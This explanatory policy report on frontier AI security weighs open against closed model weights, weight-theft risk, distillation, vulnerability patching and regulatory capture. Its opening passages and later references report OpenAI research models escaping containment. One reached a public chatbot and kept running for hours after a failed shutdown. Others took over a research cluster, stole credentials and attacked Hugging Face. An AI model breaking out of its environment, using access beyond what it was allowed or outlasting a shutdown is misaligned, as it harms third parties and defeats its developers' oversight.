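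Less than four weeks later, on 20 September, another research model got online while practising web searches on a stored copy of the internet. It found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. But the automatic shutdown failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) and Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), and Forkast reported that the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

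OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed frontier training on 1 October without internet access, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports. Later that month the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

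The September escape did far less damage than the one in July, and OpenAI noticed it after 15 minutes. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to discover what the models had done came eleven days after they got online. Even so, OpenAI had just spent two months strengthening its controls before the September escape, and its argument that the training was safe depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet.

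### How hard the weights are to steal

The standard guide to protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the research organisation RAND. It lists about 38 ways to steal a model, from guessing a password to bribing an employee or tampering with hardware. It also defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a laboratory at that level could probably stop.

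| Security level | Attacker the laboratory could probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Several days and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or a disloyal insider | Ten people, several months and up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading intelligence agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
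| 5 | The most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

Some protections are fairly simple. A laboratory can keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people reach them, and limit how much data can leave the machines that store them. The last measure works because the weights are so large. Kimi K3's take up 1.4 terabytes, so a thief limited to one megabyte per second would need more than two weeks to copy them, and someone might notice in that time. RAND thought that no laboratory could yet reach level 5, and that getting there would take years of work and help from government security agencies.

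Outsiders can only estimate how secure the laboratories are now, because a full description of their defences would help thieves. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, but said that the new standard was not meant to stop state-backed attackers or sophisticated insiders. That would put its security at about level 3 at best. In February 2025 Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended protection at about level 2 for models that reached its danger thresholds in biology or hacking. Both companies have probably improved their defences since then, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was further restricting access to its weights. None of this suggests that a laboratory could keep out a determined major power.

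The July incident gives another reason for doubt. OpenAI's models gained control of a research cluster without a human attacker guiding them. They started inside the company's network, which an outside thief would first have to enter, and the cluster ran virtual machines for research, so controlling it was not the same as having the weights. But RAND measured attackers by their people, time and money, and AI agents can now do some of the work that once required a team of professionals. Defences that would have stopped ten hackers in 2024 may fail if those hackers have a model like the one OpenAI was testing.

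None of the incidents described here was a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft or may not disclose it. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff that April but not the public, who learned of it from the New York Times in July 2024.

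### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's ability without breaking in, by distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude using more than 16 million exchanges collected through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so Anthropic would have had trouble spotting the accounts one by one.

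In June 2026 Anthropic again alleged large-scale distillation, this time linked to Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Alibaba denied it. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, because Anthropic holds the records of who used Claude. Each company also has a commercial interest in being believed. Anthropic would like customers and officials to see cheaper Chinese models as copies of its work, while Alibaba wants credit for its own research.

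If the allegations are true, keeping weights closed slows the spread of a capability but does not stop it. A company that distils a closed model and publishes the result gives everyone part of what the closed laboratory was withholding. The closed model's filters do keep the most dangerous answers out of the distilled copy, as they may have done with Kimi K3, but they would not restrict someone who stole the weights.

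### What control made possible

For much of this record, supporters of closed models can make a good case that the companies noticed, investigated and corrected the failures because they controlled the models.

Keeping a model closed lets its developer correct problems. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had led the attack, and nobody has been able to use it for research since. Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters for every customer at once. Neither company could have done this to copies that other people had downloaded.

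Control also helped a great deal with the investigation, because OpenAI had records of the models' reasoning and actions going back to May. It could trace the whole sequence from the first note on the server and publish a report, which a criminal running a model on their own hardware would not have done. Hugging Face analysed the break-in well, but on 16 July it still did not know which model was behind it, or even whether that model was open or closed.

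The reply is weakest on detection, because Hugging Face discovered and announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that the incident proved that no "single company working in secret" would solve AI safety. In OpenAI's favour, the day before it admitted responsibility for this incident, it had voluntarily described a separate escape in which a model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

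Delangue's conclusion is a reason for outsiders to inspect laboratories more closely, but a weaker reason to publish weights. The research model caused the damage before OpenAI released it, so a promise to publish it later would not have helped Hugging Face. Developers of open-weight models also have to contain their unreleased models. Once they publish a capable model, everyone who tests it with the safeguards off has to contain it too, often with far less money and staff than OpenAI.

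The reply also does not cover theft. OpenAI could shut down its research model because it still controlled the copies. A stolen copy would have kept running, and the thief would have had no reason to tell anyone what the model did next.

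## Whether wider access helps defenders or attackers more

If someone stole a hacking model, or a rival published one just as good, the damage would be smaller if defenders had already fixed the flaws it could find. People disagree about who should get such a model, and in what order, to make it likely that defenders fix those flaws first.

The signatories of the letter Microsoft hosts want defenders to have models "with comparable capabilities" to the attackers', so that they can detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in his August 2026 blog post *The Defender's Window* that he wants trusted defenders to get new capabilities first and use the few months before open-weight models catch up to repair their systems. Amodei, in his July post on Anthropic's website, doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

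Brockman hopes that AI will eventually favour defenders, because models could write much safer code and prove mathematically that a program is secure. He recommends OpenAI's security products, though he says that competitors' products would also work.

### How much a head start is worth

Suppose AI can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Vetted defenders find them all at month 0 and repair a fixed share *p* of the remaining flaws each month. Attackers get an equally good model after a capability lag of *L* months, and can then find the 1,000 × (1 − *p*)^*L* flaws that are left.

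The table uses lags of four and seven months, the two ends of AISI's estimate for hacking. The other numbers are invented. In the last two rows, 400 of the flaws are in software whose makers are outside the programme and repair nothing until the lag ends.

| Flaws left when attackers catch up | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone inside, 10% repaired per month | 656 | 478 |
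| Everyone inside, 40% repaired per month | 130 | 28 |
| 400 flaws outside, 10% of the rest repaired per month | 794 | 687 |
| 400 flaws outside, 40% of the rest repaired per month | 478 | 417 |

In this example, faster repairs help much more than a longer lag. Defenders who repair 40% of flaws a month have 130 left after four months, while those who repair 10% a month still have 478 after seven months. But fast repairs achieve far less when the programme excludes many of the people who could make them.

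Publishing the model at month 0 would not protect the outsiders, because attackers would get it at the same time and could start on all 1,000 flaws. Early publication helps the outsiders only if attackers would otherwise have had the capability before them, for instance by stealing the weights or working for a government with its own model. The letter's signatories describe attackers who already use advanced AI, whereas Brockman is thinking of attackers who don't yet have the best AI, and both kinds probably exist.

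Admitting more defenders before the lag ends works better than either, at least in this simple model, which ignores the chance that a defender misuses the access or has an account stolen. It also assumes a fixed set of flaws, whereas a more capable AI model will find flaws that the last one missed, and the race will begin again. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

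### What vetted defenders have found

Project Glasswing's partners verified at least 129,000 software flaws between April and July 2026, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports. Anthropic bases the figure on a survey of only some partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

OpenAI has published fewer totals and more individual cases from its programme, Daybreak. It used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. An attacker could have combined them to get past one of the browser's protections. Google has issued a fix. OpenAI also used the model to find three critical flaws in a popular database, and more than 400 flaws in the core of an operating system that could give an intruder greater control of a machine. In August OpenAI was still working with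 others to fix these.

These results don't show how many of the flaws people could have found without vetted access. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, but most of those tests measured how well a model turns a flaw into an attack. Epoch AI found the practical gain in discovering flaws much less clear. Anthropic says that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

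If so, Glasswing's members had less of a head start in finding flaws than in exploiting them. Defenders outside the programme could already search for flaws with ordinary models. Attackers could too, but they would have had more trouble exploiting what they found. This is an argument for widely sharing the ability to find flaws and being more cautious about sharing the ability to exploit them, as Anthropic tries to do with its filters. The two abilities can't be fully separated, because defenders often write a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious enough to repair first.

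### How fast people repair the flaws

The best public record of repairs covers open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
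| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

In late May the dashboard showed 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws. Over roughly the next five months, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. The number of reported but unpatched flaws averaged roughly 3,000, so maintainers patched a little over 3% of them each month. At that rate, about 870 of the 1,000 flaws in the example would remain after four months and 790 after seven.

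The real patch rate is probably somewhat higher, because maintainers had little time to address the newest reports, some reports were false alarms, and Anthropic may not notice every patch. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and the dashboard doesn't measure installation.

Critics think the record is worse than Anthropic presents it. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs, the number listed as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject too. Its researcher Patrick Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch two months earlier. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected in June that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic does publish coded fingerprints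 of the findings it has reported or plans to report. Outsiders will be able to check the details against these fingerprints once the details are released, but until then they can't learn anything about a flaw from its fingerprint.

Companies repair their own code much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a publicly available model. Anthropic explains that these customers were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who must first receive a confidential report. OpenAI reported in June that human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings from its scanner as fixed, across more than 30,000 codebases. None of these figures includes the number of flaws still unfixed, so they can't be converted to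 a monthly rate.

### What it costs to take part

For a volunteer who maintains an open-source program, the main burden is the time spent checking convincing AI-generated reports of flaws that turn out to be harmless or imaginary. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) found that even Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, initially had a false alarm rate of about 30% across its products. The rate fell after the company gave the models more information about the systems they were searching.

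For example, VulnCheck counted 34 published reports about curl, a program that transfers data between computers. The maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones, and had not yet assessed the other nine. If each assessment took two hours, they would have spent 50 hours to learn of six minor flaws. Since October Anthropic has offered open-source projects a scanner that leaves more of this checking to maintainers. Severity ratings are unreliable too. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of findings as critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

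Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Wider access could add to their workload, because a thousand people scanning the same program will send many reports of the same flaw. VulnCheck found that duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. Garrity had predicted this, reasoning that other people would find the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. If other researchers can find them in that time, some attackers probably can too.

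Funding can help defenders if it pays for fixing vulnerabilities as well as finding them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a scheme in which security engineers review findings before passing them to maintainers and help write the patches. Anthropic set aside $35 million in August for organisations that secure open-source software, but it provides the funding as credits for using Claude. Organisations can use the credits to draft patches, which maintainers still have to read.

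OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges that many small organisations, including hospitals, school districts and water utilities, lack the staff to run a hacking model even if a laboratory gave them one. OpenAI plans to reach them through security companies and government-supported programmes. Anthropic includes Mythos scans in Claude Security, but only for customers on its plan for large businesses, who pay for the computing they use.

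A hospital can benefit from a programme without joining it. If Microsoft is a member and repairs Windows, the hospital only has to install the update. But no supplier can correct a hospital's own mistakes, such as an old account with too many permissions. Brockman asked the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol to check a simple personal website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes. Several were bad settings, including one that would have let strangers forge emails from Brockman. The model then fixed the problems in about an hour. Many organisations could make do with a publicly available model for this sort of work.

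### Whether attacks have increased

If open-weight models gave attackers a large advantage, exploitation of software flaws should rise after the most capable ones are released. Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after comparison for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. The closest evidence comes from VulnCheck, which by November had recorded attacks on two of the 442 flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding.

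One was in Ghost, a publishing system, and the other was in Rejetto HFS, a file-sharing program. The Hacker News reported attacks on the first in May, before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and on the second in October, after the release. Two cases are far too few to show a trend, and the attackers may not have used AI at all.

Garrity thinks the low number undermines the claim that these flaws are dangerous. The number does suggest that criminals have not rushed to use them. But VulnCheck could count only publicly disclosed flaws, which were often repaired before disclosure, and a successful programme would also produce a low number because defenders would fix flaws before attackers used them. Most of the flaws that Anthropic's models found are still secret. A rise in attacks on those would be more informative, although investigators might not recognise the flaw an attacker had used.

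### Rules that bind only one side

AI laboratories' usage policies can hold back an honest defender more than an attacker. Astral Codex Ten sums up this argument as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". In July, for example, closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's complaint that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy", and fears that restrictions meant to make people safer are making them less safe.

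The July break-in is an awkward example because the attacker was not a criminal. OpenAI had switched off its own models' safeguards for a test, which a criminal could not have got it to do. The rules on closed models slow criminals down, because they have to disguise their requests and replace banned accounts. But those rules don't restrict someone who runs an open-weight model privately, so the imbalance grows as open-weight models improve.

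Vetted access can remove much of the obstacle that safeguards create for defenders. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks with different levels of approval. For an ordinary user, its safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the lowest of its three tiers, they still blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. A hospital that wanted to simulate an attack on its own systems would get little help from Defense Access, but it could hire a testing firm with Red Team Access.

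Vetting works best for defenders who can identify themselves and apply before they are attacked. Brockman advises companies to get approval early and practise investigating an attack. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which is quick for an application but slow when an intrusion takes place over a weekend.

Some defenders need a model on their own machines even if a laboratory would approve them. A hospital may not be allowed to send patients' records to an outside company, and a power plant may keep its control systems off the internet. Others may be in a country that the laboratory will not serve, or may fear another government order like the one that took Fable 5 offline. Hugging Face also had a reason it didn't know about at the time, because sending its logs to OpenAI would have given the company credentials that OpenAI's models had stolen.

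Still, Hugging Face managed with GLM-5.2, which was months behind the best closed models. Working out what an intruder did is often easier than inventing the attack. This supports giving defenders a good open-weight model, but it is a weaker reason to publish the best hacking model as soon as it exists. The case for immediate publication would be stronger if older models could no longer follow what newer ones were doing, or if defenders needed to simulate the most advanced attacks on an isolated network.

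### Why biology is different

Someone who finds a flaw in a program has usually learned most of what they need to fix it, and can distribute the fix worldwide in a day. Defending against a virus is harder, because learning how to make one more dangerous doesn't teach anyone how to protect people from it. Amodei worries that defence against a weaponised virus would take several years even in the best case.

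His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and deliver Covid vaccines. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine that December, which was very fast for a vaccine. Companies and health services then had to make and give hundreds of millions of doses. In the timeline model, defenders would have repaired nothing after four months or after seven.

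A better model might speed up vaccine design, but trials, manufacturing and distribution would still take time. If vetted biologists got access before others, they could use that time to work on measures that protect against many diseases, such as detecting outbreaks earlier or cleaning the air in buildings. Most of that work depends more on money and construction than on access to a frontier model.

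A few months' delay and wider access for defenders therefore both help much less in biology than in hacking. People who fear biological weapons need the capability to stay closed until protection exists, which could take years. Keeping it closed that long is much harder if open-weight developers keep catching up.

Some computer systems have the same problem. If a pump at a water plant runs software that its maker no longer supports, operators who find a flaw may have no remedy except to disconnect the pump.

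## Whether safety rules protect the public or the leading companies

Anthropic wants the law to require safety tests before anyone releases a highly capable model. Such tests could keep a dangerous model off the internet, but they could also protect Anthropic from some competition. Anthropic already employs people to run these tests, and a rival that publishes its weights may be unable to pass them. Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated firms rather than the public.

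Supporters of open models most often make the charge that safety rules protect the leading companies, but many companies on their side also have money at stake. An industry can also use its influence over a government to keep rules weak.

### How companies come to want regulation

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in a 1971 article, *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. He treated regulation as a product that companies buy from politicians with, among other things, campaign contributions and jobs. According to Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, he had four products in mind: subsidies, limits on who can enter a market, rules that hold back substitutes, and fixed prices. Companies usually prefer limits on entry to subsidies because they would have to share subsidies with every newcomer. They often get their way because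 each has a lot at stake in a rule, while a voter who loses a few dollars has little reason to find out about it.

Public-spirited people can help such companies without meaning to. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gives the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them too because they shut competitors for the day. Yandle had reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s and was surprised to find that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly ones.

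The investor Marc Andreessen applied the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI in 2023. His Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and his bootleggers were executives who wanted the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. Andreessen's own firm invests in AI start-ups, so people can suspect him of self-interest too. But a safety rule may be good or bad regardless of who profits from it.

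### What it takes to prove capture

Stigler thought researchers could infer a rule's purpose from who benefited. In the 1930s American states limited the size and weight of trucks, and he found stricter limits where railway journeys were shorter and trucks therefore competed more directly with trains. He took this as a sign that the railways had influenced the rules. But states with long railway journeys may also be more sparsely populated, so heavy trucks would endanger fewer people there, which would be a good reason for looser limits.

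Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a higher standard. Someone who alleges capture should:

- say what the public interest is, in terms specific enough that others could show them to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry intended this and acted on it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

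A company's gain from a rule doesn't meet this standard, because almost any regulation moves money from some people to others. Carpenter and Moss discuss American limits on workplace cotton dust. Once the large firms had paid for the equipment they needed to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and one economist concluded that they liked the barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule might have lasted because laws are hard to change or because the public supported it. The leading AI laboratories are in a similar position to the large firms, since they have already paid for safety teams that a newcomer would have to build.

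Carpenter and Moss accept that this demanding standard may cause people to miss some real capture. Companies seldom write down that they want to harm the public. Even a frank document may prove little. In 1892 a lawyer wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that had created the new federal railway regulator, because the regulator would come to share the railways' view. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one lawyer expected.

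### How a rule could favour the leaders

Suppose a law costs every AI developer $5 million a year for testers, lawyers and reports, and each developer normally keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Cost of the law as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 25% |
| Profit before the law | $2 billion | $4 million |
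| Profit after the law | $1.995 billion | A loss of $1 million |

As a share of revenue, the law costs the small developer 500 times as much as the large one. But the large developer doesn't necessarily gain. If the small developer closed and all its customers moved to the large one, the large one would earn an extra $4 million in profit, which is less than the law costs it. It gains only if the law removes at least two such rivals, or one that would have grown. Whether a rule benefits the leading companies therefore depends partly on how many future competitors it would keep out.

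Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem with an exemption. If the law applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, the small developer pays nothing. A company just over that threshold then pays the largest share of its revenue, 1%.

Licensing is harder to fix this way, because the developer needs permission and may have to wait for it. According to an AI Frontiers article, members of Congress from both parties have repeatedly proposed allowing open release of frontier models only if a regulator licenses them as low-risk. Under these proposals, uploading or downloading an unlicensed model would be a crime. The article also says that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for licensing of frontier developers.

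Open developers cannot meet some duties, however much they spend. If a law required developers to monitor every user or be able to shut down every copy of a model, a closed laboratory could comply using its existing systems, but Moonshot could not, because it has no connection to the copies on other people's machines. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that lawmakers too often assume that one company makes a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards.

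California may soon face this question. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed giving the state emergency authority to shut down AI (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). A developer of open-weight models could obey an order to switch off its own service. But if developers had to guarantee that a shutdown would reach every copy, nobody could legally publish the weights of a model the law covered.

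### What the laws require of small and open developers

California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December and, on 27 March 2026, a heavily amended version that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025.

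| | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the heaviest duties | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Presumed to include those trained with more than 10²⁵ |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Any company with such a model |
| Smaller developers of such models | A short public report, reports of serious incidents, and no misleading claims about risk | The full duties, with simpler ways to comply |
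| Open-weight models | The same duties as closed ones | Less paperwork for open-source models, but only below the level of the heaviest duties |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Without undue delay |

Neither American law requires a licence. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. The developer chooses its own standards. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also avoids duties that open developers could not meet. The plan has to cover the security of "unreleased" weights, so a company can still publish its weights. The company has to report an incident only after discovering it, so it doesn't break the law if someone misuses a private copy without its knowledge.

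New York's amended law is worded much like California's (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Unlike California's, it exempts universities doing academic research, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. When Governor Hochul signed the original act, she wrote in her memo that if an incident involved a model modified by an unconnected third party, the developer's report could describe the limits of what the developer knew (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

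The European law is harder on open developers. Below the higher threshold, it excuses open-source models from some documentation, though their developers must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Under the European Commission's guidance, a licence that restricts use above a certain size doesn't count as open-source. The licences for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open, which require some large companies to make a separate agreement, would probably not qualify. Above the threshold, every developer must assess and reduce serious risks, and track incidents. An open developer can test a model before publishing it, but afterwards can track only the incidents that others report.

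The computing power used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per text fragment for each weight the model uses at a step. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion weights at a step, so a model like it would cross the European threshold after about 40 trillion fragments and the American one after about 400 trillion. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion. Later rounds of training add to the total, but an efficient open model could be very capable and still remain below the American threshold.

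Thresholds protect small and efficient developers but make the rules somewhat less safe. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that a broad definition of frontier AI would burden fairly harmless models. But a narrow one misses dangerous models, and California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk too. Starting in January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

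### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, about two weeks after SB 53 became law, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

Dario Amodei replied a week later that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had supported it partly for this reason. He wrote that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us".

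The reply is convincing about SB 53. In the earlier example, the small developer would be exempt and Anthropic would pay to comply. The law probably does cost Anthropic less than it costs some other large companies, because the legislature based it on plans that the major developers had already published voluntarily. That could give Anthropic a small advantage over a large rival that had done less, but it would do little to keep newcomers out.

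Sacks has a stronger case against the tests that Amodei proposed in July 2026. A closed model could pass them with the help of server-side filters, which an open model can't rely on. The technology writer Masnick (2026) answered Amodei in *frontier models* with the headline that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good".

Anthropic has promoted such rules and would benefit from them. Whether they would harm the public depends on how dangerous the models they block are. If publishing a model would let thousands of people break into hospital computer systems, blocking it would serve both the public and Anthropic. If the model added almost no danger, the public would lose a useful product with little gain in safety. Anyone who accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, or defends it against that charge, therefore has to take a position on how much risk open release adds.

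AI Frontiers, which opposes licensing, would if necessary accept a requirement for outside evaluation before release. Developers would share the results with government institutes and explain in writing why they decided to publish. This is quite close to Amodei's proposal and differs mainly in who decides what happens after a bad result.

### Two bills in Massachusetts

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI backed different versions of a frontier safety bill in Massachusetts. Axios reports that Anthropic's preferred version required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports on the findings. The state's attorney general could sue companies for civil penalties if they did not comply. The version OpenAI endorsed a few weeks later included none of these provisions.

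Anthropic may have supported the stricter version because it thought the public needed it, or because it expected to handle the tests more easily than its rivals. OpenAI may have thought the tests excessive, or wanted to avoid them. Public-spirited and selfish explanations fit their positions equally well, which is why Carpenter and Moss want evidence of intent as well as motive.

The six-monthly tests would also be harder on open developers, who can't recall a model that fails one after its release.

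### What the companies spend

Federal disclosures for 2025 show that Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $3 million on lobbying, Nvidia about $5 million and Meta about $26 million. These totals cover every issue the companies lobbied on, including chip exports and children's safety, so they don't show how much each spent lobbying on open weights.

Campaign spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums, collected $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who gave his own money. The committee wants one national framework instead of differing state laws, and its first declared target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. By then Meta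 had committed $65 million to its own committees for state elections.

The most heavily funded campaign is against state regulation, which makes it hard to believe that the industry as a whole wants strict rules to keep out newcomers. Anthropic's donation is still large and is good evidence that the company is trying to influence the law, but it doesn't show whether the company's reasons are commercial.

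### Who profits from open models

Twenty-five companies initially signed the July 2026 letter, arguing that open weights improve security. Microsoft, one of the signatories, sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service and owns a large stake in the company, so the statement in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model is slightly too strong. Most of the signatories made or rented out hardware, sold software and security products, or invested in start-ups. The model developers among them, such as Meta and Mistral, already published weights.

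Nvidia has a commercial interest in good open models because they bring it more customers. Google and Amazon design some of their own AI chips, but a bank that wants to run a downloaded model in its own building has to buy chips, and Nvidia is the largest seller. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said early in 2026 that open models produced about a quarter of all AI output.

The signatories also asked for public spending on datasets and for wider access to computing power for start-ups and researchers. This fits Stigler's account of industries seeking subsidies, since some of the money would probably be spent on Nvidia's chips. The signatories also urged officials not to treat distillation in general as misappropriation, which would help companies that train models on a closed competitor's answers. Each request might be good policy even if it also benefits particular companies.

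OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days, after their absence had attracted attention. Their signatures are weak evidence that the letter was right, because signing didn't commit them to publishing their best models.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes that how a company makes money can help predict its position. The prediction is imperfect because, although plentiful open models could force Anthropic and OpenAI to cut their prices, restrictions could also hurt them by making AI more expensive and slowing its adoption.

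By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Nvidia's conduct doesn't prove capture any more than Anthropic's does. Nvidia has openly tried to influence policy and would profit if it succeeded, but a critic would still have to show that officials dropped a restriction the public needed and that lobbying was a large part of the reason. Volunteers who build open software have much less money for lobbying. Slater describes how open-source developers won changes to California's rules, but says that such results take legal and technical expertise.

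### When companies want weak rules

Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which companies weaken rules in ways that go against the public interest. They think the alarm about capture in recent decades has had more to do with this than with barriers to newcomers. Companies also find it easier to agree on weak rules, because weak rules save nearly all of them money, while a barrier helps some firms and hurts others.

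SB 53 became much weaker before it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The opponents included business groups such as the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group.

| Earlier version | After the changes |
|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 | No required audits |
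| Heaviest duties above $100 million in revenue | Heaviest duties above $500 million |
| Penalties of up to $10 million | Penalties of up to $1 million |
| Public disclosure of risk assessments for models used internally | Confidential summaries for a state office |
| Whistleblower protection for employees and contractors | Protection for some employees only |

This is unusually good evidence that industry pressure changed an AI law, though it is less clear that every change was against the public interest. The higher revenue threshold spared medium-sized companies a cost that larger ones can bear more easily. A change like that can look like industry weakening the law even when it makes the law less favorable to the largest companies. The lower penalty is harder to defend, because a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour.

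New York also weakened its bill before it became law. The legislature's version would have forbidden companies to deploy models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but negotiations with Governor Hochul removed this ban, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The legislature's version also applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. The final law's threshold is based on revenue instead, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) points out that most AI developers don't have much revenue yet. A well-funded start-up could therefore train a very dangerous model and have only the lighter duties.

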